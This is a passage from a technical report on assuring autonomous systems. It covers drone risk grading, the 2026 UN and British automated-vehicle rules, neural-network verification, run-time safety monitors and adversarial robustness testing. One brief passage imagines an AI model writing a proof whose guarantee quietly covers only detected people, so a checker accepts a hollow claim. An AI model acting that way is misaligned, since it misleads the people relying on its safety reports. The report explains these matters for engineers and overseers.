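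SORA uses the word "robustness" in an unusual sense. It grades a safety measure, such as a parachute, as low, medium or high on both the safety gain it provides and the proof that the gain is real. The lower of the two grades is the measure's robustness. For proof, a low grade usually means that the operator simply declares that the measure works, a medium grade means that the operator has supporting evidence such as tests, and a high grade means that a competent third party has accepted the evidence. A parachute that provides a high safety gain therefore usually has low robustness if the only proof is the operator's declaration.

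Suppose that a company wants to deliver parcels with a two-metre drone, at up to 20 metres per second, over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre. The suburb's airspace has little other traffic. Under SORA's 2024 version, the drone's size and speed and the population put the flight in ground risk class 6. The company has a parachute that it believes would prevent 99 percent of deaths in a crash. The credit it gets depends on the proof:

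| Proof for the parachute | Robustness | Ground risk class | Assurance level for the whole operation (I to VI) | Loss of control tolerated, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own declaration | Low, no credit | 6 | V | 1 in 100,000 |
| Test results | Medium | 5 | IV | 1 in 10,000 |
| Test results that a third party has accepted | High | 4 | III | 1 in 1,000 |

The classes follow from expected deaths per flight hour. If a crash endangers everyone within an area of about 65 square metres, it endangers 0.065 people on average in this suburb. Without credit for a parachute, one loss of control per 100,000 hours gives 0.65 expected deaths per million flight hours, just under SORA's target of one. A parachute with medium robustness counts as preventing 90 percent of the deaths, so the drone may lose control ten times as often. High robustness counts as preventing 99 percent,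 so it may lose control 100 times as often.

SORA keeps aviation's numerical safety target while adjusting the amount of evidence to the risk. The company can provide stronger evidence that the parachute works, or use a more reliable drone. But the method relies on broad classes and on a population figure for the suburb that may be too low on the day of a street festival. It also doesn't solve the problem of learned components, because if the drone uses a neural network to choose a landing spot, somebody still has to produce evidence that the network chooses safely.

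### The UN rules of June 2026

Road authorities have traditionally approved cars by running fixed tests on parts such as brakes and seat belts, and have examined drivers separately. A self-driving car is both vehicle and driver, and no fixed test covers every situation a driver meets.

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body known as WP.29, adopted the first global rules for these cars. As Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains, they cover systems that perform the whole driving task in stated conditions, including those that may ask a person to take over. WP.29 adopted two parallel texts because its members belong to two different treaties:

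- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether to put it into national law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), from a service that tracks vehicle rules, twelve parties voted for it, including the EU, China, Japan and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.
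- Draft UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement that the EU, Japan and South Korea use. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The central requirement of the UNECE's draft global regulation is that an automated driving system must be "free from unreasonable safety risk" (quoted in Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026) and must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The draft also has more specific requirements, but *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, found no quantitative ones. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision",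 and if it can't avoid a collision it must try to make it less severe.

Suppose a company wants approval for a robot taxi that will serve one city at up to 50 kilometres an hour, in rain but not in snow. The company must first describe these operating conditions, including the types of road and the other traffic. Auditors then examine its safety management system, the procedures it uses to find hazards, control software changes and learn from incidents throughout the taxi's life.

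The company must also test the taxi in simulation, on a test track and on real roads. Simulation can cover thousands of variations on rare and dangerous events. On a test track, engineers can send a child-sized dummy into the taxi's path at an exact moment. Trials on real roads expose the taxi to things that nobody thought of simulating. Because a simulator can be wrong, the company has to show that the simulator is credible, for instance by comparing simulated and measured braking distances on wet asphalt.

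The company then assembles its evidence into a safety case, which the authority reviews. The authority may also order its own tests. After approval, the taxi must record safety-relevant data, and the company must promptly notify the authority of critical incidents. According to Holzer's *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*, the company must also send regular reports on mileage, operating time and incidents. The authority needs the mileage to interpret the number of incidents, because ten collisions in a million kilometres is a thousand times the rate of ten in a billion.

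### Who is the competent and careful driver?

Using a human driver as the benchmark requires somebody to decide how that human drives. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) treats the driver as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they apply it, and the guidance does not presume that any method is better than another. The same entry records a British proposal of 31 May that distinguishes an approach based on a reference driver from one based on behaviour.

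UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule on systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, shows how a reference driver can work. It includes a model of a skilled driver who needs 0.4 seconds to recognise a danger and another 0.75 seconds before the brakes begin to act, and who then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 kilometres an hour, this driver covers about 19 metres before braking and a little over 20 more before stopping. If the car in front swerves aside and reveals a stationary vehicle 30 metres ahead, the model driver would hit it, so the system is allowed to hit it too. If the vehicle is 60 metres ahead, the model driver would stop in time, so the system must as well.

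This test has a definite threshold, but it covers only a few motorway manoeuvres. A machine could react faster than any human and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry that a learner driver would notice. A behaviour-based approach would look at habits that prevent emergencies, such as slowing beside parked cars that might hide a child. These habits matter more on city streets than on motorways and are harder to quantify.

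Manufacturers could also compare crash rates, but crash statistics include drunk and speeding drivers, so a machine that matches the average is not as safe as a competent and careful driver. A better comparison requires removing bad drivers from the data, and the result depends on which drivers the manufacturer removes. Under the draft guidance, manufacturers should select and interpret such data appropriately.

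### The missing pass marks

Consumer advocates and carmakers both told the US road safety agency, NHTSA, that the safety rule's comparison with human drivers needs objective criteria. Consumer Reports (2026) called the comparison insufficient without them, and the trade group Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objected that it "lacks objective measurement criteria". The Alliance also said that manufacturers cannot tell when they have done enough validation, because they have to cover all "reasonably foreseeable" situations, which in its view leaves an infinite number to test. It considered the flat ban on causing collisions impossible to meet, since sensors get blocked and other road users do unpredictable things.

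They disagree about the remedy. Consumer Reports wants independent experts to check safety cases, because otherwise the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. The Alliance opposes approval before sale, which US law doesn't require, and would rely for now on the absence of unreasonable risk, a principle that also sets no numerical limit. Despite its complaints, the Alliance supported adopting the global rules.

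A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the texts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The drafters chose this approach partly because the same text has to cover a private car that drives itself only on motorways and a shuttle with no driver's seat, whatever sensors or software they use. Siddartha Khastgir, an expert on automated driving quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls this a "technology neutral and use-case agnostic approach". Another reason is that good numbers were not available. The Alliance itself quotes NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist". Setting a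 number too early could also do harm, because manufacturers would tune their systems to it and neglect whatever it left out.

These are good reasons for not fixing a single test, but without one the assessor has a heavy load. The Alliance doubts that any country yet has the technical capacity to review safety cases as deeply as the rules expect. AAMVA (2026), the association of American vehicle licensing officials, supports the rules' focus on outcomes but wants third parties to review safety cases and manufacturers to publish summaries. ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, argued that the paper checks in draft EU rules cannot show that a car obeys another country's traffic laws, and asked for road tests in that country.

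A safety case doesn't fit American law, which requires federal vehicle standards to be objective and has manufacturers certify their own cars against them. Sidley expected that the United States almost certainly would not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. China's representative told the drafters in January that China had based a national regulation on the draft, with more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

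Work on the gaps continues. By 13 November 2026 the experts had submitted a guidance document for the November meeting of WP.29 and set up workshops on putting the rules into practice. Several papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) deal with questions that are still open. Japan wants to examine cars in which one AI model does everything from interpreting images to choosing the next move, because investigators may be unable to find out why such a car crashed, a tracing problem that aviation also faces. The European Commission tested two possible warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832.

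Another paper, from Britain, found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, offered in its original version an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. It based this figure on accident data and allowed manufacturers to use other measures. At an average of 50 kilometres an hour, the figure amounts to one death per 500 million kilometres. Aviation's total allowance for catastrophes caused by system failures is also one per ten million flight hours, but a single aviation catastrophe can kill hundreds of people. The road figure also covers deaths from every cause, whereas the aviation figure leaves out pilots'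 mistakes and bad weather.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UN rules mainly concern the vehicle and its manufacturer. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also settles who is responsible once the vehicle is on the road. Each authorised vehicle needs a company that is responsible for how it drives, and operators of vehicles with nobody on board who can take over need a separate licence. A person in the car who is not driving is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Companies that give false safety information commit a crime.

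The Act uses the same benchmark as the UN. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles that aims to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer overall than they would otherwise be. The Act is more realistic than the UN text about obeying the law. The UN text requires automated driving systems to comply with traffic rules, whereas under the Act a vehicle drives legally if its risk of committing an offence is acceptably low. This allows for a car that crosses a solid white line to get round a fallen tree, but someone must still decide what level of risk is acceptable.

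Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to inform the technical requirements for approval in Britain, with the Act adding authorisation, licensing and supervision. In July 2026, much of the detailed legislation had yet to be made. The Act also obliges the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to publish regular reports, so the public should be able to compare the results with the statement of safety principles. The Act sets no numerical safety threshold, but ministers could include one in the statement without a new law.

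## Can the behaviour of an autonomous system be proved correct?

Road and aviation regulators rely on safety cases and tests partly because nobody can prove that a whole car or aircraft is safe. Engineers can still prove useful things about an autonomous system if they state their assumptions. The delivery robot is a simple example. It travels at 1.5 metres per second and must never come within 0.5 metres of a person while moving. Suppose that it starts braking at most 0.2 seconds after its camera network detects somebody, and that its brakes then slow it by at least 1.5 metres per second every second. The proof has four steps:

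1. During the 0.2-second reaction time, the robot travels at most 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 metres.
2. Braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so the robot needs at most 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 metres to brake.
3. The robot therefore stops within 1.05 metres of the place where it detected the person.
4. If the person is standing still and was at least 1.55 metres away at that moment, at least 0.5 metres remain between them.

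The proof is sound, and it covers every street at every hour, which no number of test trips could do. But it holds only where its assumptions are true. Engineers can measure the speed, reaction time and braking, and recalculate if they change. If wet leaves halve the deceleration, the robot needs 1.5 metres to brake and must detect the person at 2.3 metres. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in the 1.2 seconds the robot takes to stop, so on dry ground the robot must detect them at 3.35 metres.

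The detection assumption is harder to check. The calculation does not ensure that the network detects a person at 1.55 metres, so the robot's safety now depends on a claim about a learned component.

Engineers use three main kinds of proof for autonomous systems, and each takes something different for granted.

| Kind of proof | What engineers check | What they could prove about the robot | What they take for granted |
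|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Every sequence of decisions that a rule-based program can make | It never drives on while its software records a person in its path | The sensors supply correct information |
| Neural-network verification | A network's outputs for every input in a stated region | The network still detects the person in a given photo after any tiny change to the pixels | The region contains the inputs that matter |
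| Closed-loop analysis | The controller and the physics together, over time | It always stops at least 0.5 metres from a detected person | The equations match the real robot |

### Checking every decision

Many autonomous systems have one program that decides what to do and separate software that controls the motors. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), shows how to check the deciding program by itself. They write it as a "rational agent", a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a stored piece of information, such as "person ahead", which may be wrong.

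NASA's researchers translated the Remote Agent's code by hand. Dennis and colleagues avoid this step by using a program model checker, which explores every possible run of the actual code. They list the information that the sensors could deliver, and the checker supplies it in every combination. If the delivery robot receives four yes-or-no signals (person ahead, kerb ahead, low battery and a "resume" command from the depot), it can receive 16 combinations at each step and 4,096 sequences in three steps. The checker might find a sequence that a tester might never try, in which a "resume" command arrives just after the robot detects a person and cancels the emergency stop.

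Webster and colleagues used this method to check the program controlling a pilotless aircraft against Britain's Rules of the Air. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) compares this to checking that a human pilot obeys the rules. But the rules run to about 15,000 words, and some passages are ambiguous. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) concludes that formalising all of them would not be practical, so a proof of this kind covers only the rules that somebody has translated into logic.

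The checker runs before the aircraft flies, so it doesn't slow the program down. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which recommends the same approach for robots, also suggests translating the logical properties back into ordinary language. People without training in logic could then check that engineers had proved the right properties.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent never believes that something bad happens and never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe. They deliberately stop short of proving that nothing bad ever happens, arguing that a model of the whole outside world would contain many hidden assumptions and that users might mistake a proof about the model for a guarantee about reality. The drawback is that a robot could satisfy these properties while driving at a person its software has failed to record.

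The proof is still useful after an accident, because it helps investigators separate bad information from bad decisions. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2020) gives the example of two cars that break the speed limit. One has stored the wrong limit, while the other speeds because its software calculated that speeding was the best way to avoid a crash. Certifiers would want to treat these cases differently, and they can tell which one occurred if a rational agent makes the car's decisions.

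### Putting bounds on a neural network

A neural network has no explicit beliefs or rules to check. Engineers can instead choose a region of inputs and try to prove that the network's output has some property everywhere in that region. A program called a verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

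Verifiers usually calculate the range of values that each part of the network can take. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates the main difficulty with a tiny example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, then adds them to get z.

Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so a simple verifier calculates that z lies between −4 and 4. But z equals 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. If the safety limit were 3, the simple verifier could not prove that z stays below 3, although it does. Better verifiers keep track of how each value depends on the original inputs, and in this example they find the exact range.

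Most of these networks also contain thousands of units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If a unit's input could be either positive or negative, the verifier may have to split the problem into two cases. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to check. Verifiers therefore split a unit only when their bounds are too loose to give an answer.

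*Reluplex* (2017) shows that verifying properties of neural networks with ReLU activations is NP-complete, and every known method guaranteed to reach an answer can take exponential time in the worst case. Engineers can use a "complete" verifier, which always reaches an answer eventually but may take impractically long, or an "incomplete" one, which doesn't split cases and may fail to reach an answer.

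### The collision-avoidance networks

The researchers who built Reluplex tested it on an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Developers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes.

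Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, the other aircraft's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height.

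Testers had already tried the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so it could still give bad advice in a situation between the tested ones. The researchers specified ten properties and tried to prove them for the relevant networks. The table lists seven of them.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total computing time |
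|---|---|---|---|
| With another aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
| With a distant, much slower aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41; time ran out on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
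| With an aircraft near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With a large difference in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Time ran out | Not given |
| With a large difference in height and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The 35 counterexamples in the third row arose because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the fault was in the property rather than the networks. The counterexample in the last row was a real discrepancy with the original table, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining the network.

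These proofs don't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because they cover the advice but not how the aircraft moves. Reluplex also uses rounded arithmetic to save time. The researchers checked that rounding errors stayed small, but acknowledged that this did not make the proofs fully rigorous.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

Neural network verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017, and researchers compare them in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams worked on 25 sets of problems. The latest report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in total.

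One set has 186 problems about the ACAS Xu networks, some of which originally took days or were never solved. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The table shows how the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did on this set and six others.

| Problem set | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
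| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Object detection, with a simplified network | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Object recognition indoors when the camera moves slightly | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Image classifiers chosen because they are hard to verify | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

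VGG16 was the largest network, with 138 million parameters (the numbers set during training). The vision transformers have only about 70,000 each, but the winning tool solved a much smaller share of their verification problems. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The type of network, its training and the size of the input region also matter. The traffic sign networks, for instance, restrict most of their parameters to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy. No tool proved any property of these networks, mainly because most of the properties were false.

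The regions are also very small compared with the variation a robot encounters on a street. In the indoor set, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The delivery robot moves 15 centimetres between images if its camera takes ten a second. That is 15,000 times as far, so a proof that covers the indoor distance provides almost no evidence about the robot's movement.

Computer memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs takes up about four gigabytes before verification begins. They tried splitting the work between two graphics processors. One method halved the memory each processor needed, but its bounds on deeper networks were too loose to be useful. Another cut peak memory use by 34 to 39 percent and gave the same bounds as a single processor.

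Verifiers don't yet handle complete language models. Ladner and Althoff (2026) could analyse them only one layer at a time in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. Another obstacle is that a proof about every input is practical only if a compact rule describes the set of inputs (*From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, 2026). "Every text of up to ten words" isn't such a rule, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten words.

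### Can people trust the verifier?

A verifier is a complicated program and can contain mistakes. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The organisers rejected one answer from the winner and 94 from the tool in fourth place because they were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

Wrongly reported proofs in the transformer set would also probably go unnoticed, because its designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in that set, 77 more than the winner, but had ten answers rejected in other sets.

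Rounding can make two tools disagree without either losing points. On at least one of 50 problems about cruise control, the winning tool reported a proof while two others reported a counterexample. Computers round numbers slightly differently, so the rules don't count a counterexample as a mistake if it misses the limit by less than 0.0001. Engineers can avoid such borderline cases by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

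The organisers eventually want every verifier to produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check.

### Adding the physics

To prove that an aircraft avoids a collision or a robot stops in time, engineers have to analyse the controller together with the machine's motion. This is called closed-loop analysis because the controller's output changes the machine's position, which changes the controller's next input.

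One approach is to start from a set of possible positions and speeds, bound the controller's output for all of them, and use the equations of motion to bound the next positions and speeds. Engineers repeat this for as many steps as they need. Each step makes the bounds a little looser, so after many steps they may be too loose to prove anything.

Another approach is to find a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. For the robot and a person standing ahead of it, a suitable condition is

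distance ≥ 0.5 + 0.2v + v²/3,

where v is the robot's speed in metres per second. The terms are the half-metre rule, the distance covered while reacting and the braking distance. At full speed the right-hand side is 1.55 metres, and at half speed it is only 0.84. As long as the condition is true, the robot can still stop in time, so the controller only has to brake before the condition becomes false. The engineers don't need to predict the rest of the journey.

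Finding such a condition is easy for a robot that moves in a straight line, but much harder for a drone. Researchers can train a neural network to propose a condition and then check it with a verifier. One problem set in the 2026 competition is about a function that should fall steadily as a drone settles into stable flight, much as a ball loses height while rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Two tools solved all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. However, these problems represent the drone's physics with a small neural network trained to imitate the real equations, so the proofs are about the imitation. Engineers would still have to show how closely it matches a real drone.

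### A simple monitor for a complex controller

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is a well-known version of run-time assurance. Engineers verify the monitor and the simple backup controller it switches to, so the main controller can be complex and contain learned components.

For the delivery robot, the backup controller only brakes. The monitor could use a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object ahead ten times a second. The robot travels up to 0.15 metres between measurements, so at full speed the monitor should trigger braking when an object is closer than 1.7 metres. If the scanner works, the robot then obeys the half-metre rule for people standing ahead of it, however badly the camera network performs.

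The monitor brakes for any object, so it doesn't need to recognise people. This makes the monitor easy to verify but the robot less useful. On a narrow pavement, the robot would keep stopping for bins, hedges and lamp posts. The designers could let the camera network overrule the scanner when it identifies a harmless object, but the robot's safety would then depend on the network again. They could also make the robot drive more slowly, so that it could come closer to objects before braking.

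Braking isn't always safe either. A robot that stops halfway across a road may get hit, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. Laser scanners can miss glass doors, and heavy rain can affect the scanner and the camera at once. The design protects people from the network's mistakes only if the monitor doesn't make the same mistakes at the same time.

### The taxiing aircraft

In an experiment in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, Collins Aerospace and its partners built run-time assurance around a neural network that helped an aircraft taxi. The network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. Several kinds of monitor checked whether the aircraft was still safe. In simulation, the complete system kept the aircraft safe even when the network was faulty. The experiment showed that the design can work, but not how often the monitors would miss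 a fault in service.

Researchers have also tried to prove properties of a network that taxis an aircraft, and their version of the task became one of the competition's problem sets. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, and nobody can describe which combinations of them look like a taxiway. The researchers therefore trained a second network to generate the images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. They joined this generator to the controller, so the verifier has to consider only those four numbers.

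The verifier then checks whether the controller's output stays close to a simple linear formula, within a stated margin. If it does, engineers can analyse the aircraft's motion using the formula and the margin instead of the network. Nine tools in the 2026 competition solved all 60 problems, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other.

This avoids the difficulty of describing images, but the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If the generator's training images contained no snow, the proofs don't apply to a snowy taxiway. Engineers also have to show that the generated images are close enough to what the real camera records.

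### Nobody can define a pedestrian

Many critics of formal verification think these proofs leave out the hardest part of the problem, because nobody can specify what a person looks like in a camera image. On this view, engineers can prove only the easy things, and an impressive proof about the brakes may draw attention away from errors in recognising people.

The usual way to verify an image network starts with a photo that somebody has labelled as showing a pedestrian. The verifier then proves that the network gives the same answer for every image that differs from the photo by a tiny amount. The label takes the place of a definition of a pedestrian, but only for images almost identical to that photo. The proof doesn't cover images of a different pedestrian, or of the same pedestrian a second later.

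One reply is to give the component a contract. The contract for the robot's camera network might require it to report any person standing in the robot's path in daylight by the time the robot is 1.55 metres away. The rest of the proof can then rely on the contract without defining a person. Testers can check it by having people stand in front of the robot and measuring the distance at which the network responds. They still need to agree on whether a child in a cardboard box counts as a person, but that is much easier than describing the child in pixels.

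The contract lets engineers know exactly what they need to test, though it doesn't make the network any better. Because of the proof, they can measure how often the network detects a standing person too late, instead of having to ask whether the robot is safe.

Monitors are another option, since a laser scanner can detect an object without a definition of what it is. They work well when a machine can treat every object alike, as on a taxiway that should be empty, but less well on a crowded pavement, where a robot has to tell a lamp post from a toddler who may step out.

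Statistics can supply the remaining evidence. Two of the tools in the competition use conformal prediction when a network is too large for an ordinary proof. For the robot, engineers could run 999 trials, chosen at random from the conditions in which it will operate, and record the distance at which the network first detects the person in each. Suppose the shortest distance is 1.8 metres. If the next encounter comes from the same mix of conditions, there is at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the network will detect the person at a shorter distance than that.

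This guarantee needs no definition of a person and no access to the inside of the network. But a robot that meets 1,000 people a day could still detect one too late every day. The guarantee also fails if conditions change, for instance when winter comes.

A robot's chances of missing a person in successive images are not independent. If a network misses someone in a dark coat against a dark wall, it will probably miss them again a tenth of a second later. Engineers who treat each image as a separate chance to detect the person can therefore greatly underestimate the risk. For example, a robot whose camera first captures a person at 3.05 metres takes ten images before it is 1.55 metres away. If it had a 10 percent chance of missing the person in each image, and these chances were independent, it would miss all ten only once in ten billion encounters.

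The critics are therefore right that nobody can prove that a camera network recognises people, but other proofs are still useful. If engineers can prove that the robot is safe whenever the network detects people in time, they can concentrate their testing on detection. The proof is misleading only if somebody presents it without that condition.

### When AI writes the proofs

Proofs about software used to take so much expert labour that few companies could afford them, but ARIA now expects its cybersecurity teams to use AI to build and verify each component within weeks.

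AI can also write verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, using the coding assistant Claude Code for two months. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, against 3,164 for the winner, which several universities have developed over years. The organisers rejected none of Vibecheck's answers.

As in Dalrymple's gatekeeper plan, a small checking program lets engineers accept proofs from AI models that they would not trust to drive the robot. This could change their work in several ways:

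- They can prove the software correct again after every update, which might have caught the Remote Agent's deadlock.
- They can verify ordinary software that used to be too unimportant to justify the cost, such as the program that passes messages between the robot's scanner and its brakes.
- They can formalise more of the rules. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into specifications that a computer could check. AI models can now help to draft such specifications, even for a document as long as the Rules of the Air.

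However, when an AI model points out that a passage in the rules has two possible meanings, the aviation authority has to decide which one it wants. Someone also has to choose the delivery robot's half-metre limit. These are decisions about what people are owed, and a proof can only show whether a system complies with them.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove the need for measurement either. No AI model can deduce how well the brakes work on wet leaves, or how often the camera network will meet a person in a costume. Better provers also can't fix a network that lacks the required properties. At least 36 of the 45 properties in the traffic sign set were false, and the only remedy is to change the network or relax the requirements.

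AI also makes it more important to read the statement that has been proved. Suppose a company asks an AI model to write the robot's software, its specification and the proof. The model might produce a valid proof that the robot never comes within half a metre of "any person it has detected". A robot that detects nobody would satisfy this. The checker would accept the proof because it checks only whether the conclusion follows, so somebody has to notice that the guarantee covers only people the robot has detected.

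## How is robustness measured?

The proof about the delivery robot leaves testers to find out how often its camera network detects people in time. If the network has to be robust, they also need to know how often it does so in fog, with a dirty lens, or when somebody is trying to fool it. Suppose the maker announces that the network is "95 percent robust". Like any robustness requirement, the figure needs a statement of what may change, by how much, and how much loss of performance is acceptable. (SORA, the method for assessing drone flights, uses the word differently and also grades the proof behind a safety measure.)

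The maker could write three requirements:

| What may change | By how much | What loss is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Any values in the image, chosen by an attacker | At most 4 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness | The network still detects 90 percent of people |
| Fog | Visibility down to 50 metres | Detection falls by at most 2 percentage points |
| Objects that the training images did not include | No agreed scale | The robot notices 95 percent of them and stops |

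Each needs its own kind of test.

### Small changes that do the most harm

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. A common way to find one is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker calculates which direction of change in each image value would most increase the network's error, takes a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds a set limit, and repeats. The usual metric is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack.

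The standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Some use the network's internal calculations, while others use only its outputs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their results on AutoAttack. Its tasks include CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has larger photos in 1,000 categories.

| Task and limit on each value | Network | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack |
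|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Top of the leaderboard, April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | Most robust of 30 leaderboard networks | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The robust networks owe their results mainly to adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and make it learn from the altered images. The ImageNet result comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which notes that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports a higher result, 71.0 percent on ImageNet under the same attack, for a network outside those 30 that has a billion parameters and was trained on a billion images.

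Robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a better attack may find harmful changes that AutoAttack missed. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, invites researchers to design attacks for particular networks. Such attacks lowered one entry from 71.28 to 64.20 percent and another from 18.50 to 7.40. A third entry led the CIFAR-10 table with 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, but fell to second place when a tailored attack lowered its score to 73.10. The best ImageNet network in the table above uses the same technique as the third entry, so its 62.12 percent may also be slightly too high.

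Weaker attacks make networks look more robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes results for ImageNet networks under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. Eleven of them scored between 2.3 and 6 points higher under PGD, the weaker attack, with the same limit on changes to the image. A buyer comparing two robots therefore needs to know which attack each maker used in testing.

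Neural-network verification gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, since it proves that no allowed change to an input can alter the network's answer. For one CIFAR-10 network from 2020, attacks showed that robust accuracy was at most 32.64 percent and proofs showed that it was at least 32.24 percent, so the true figure is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But this network classified only 44.73 percent of unaltered images correctly.

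### A guarantee with a radius

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee for networks that are too large for ordinary proofs. It treats the network as a sealed box and works in three steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on each copy.
3. Take the most common answer as the result, and let p be the share of copies that gave it.

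If p is above one half, the result cannot change as long as the alteration to the image is smaller than the certified radius:

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

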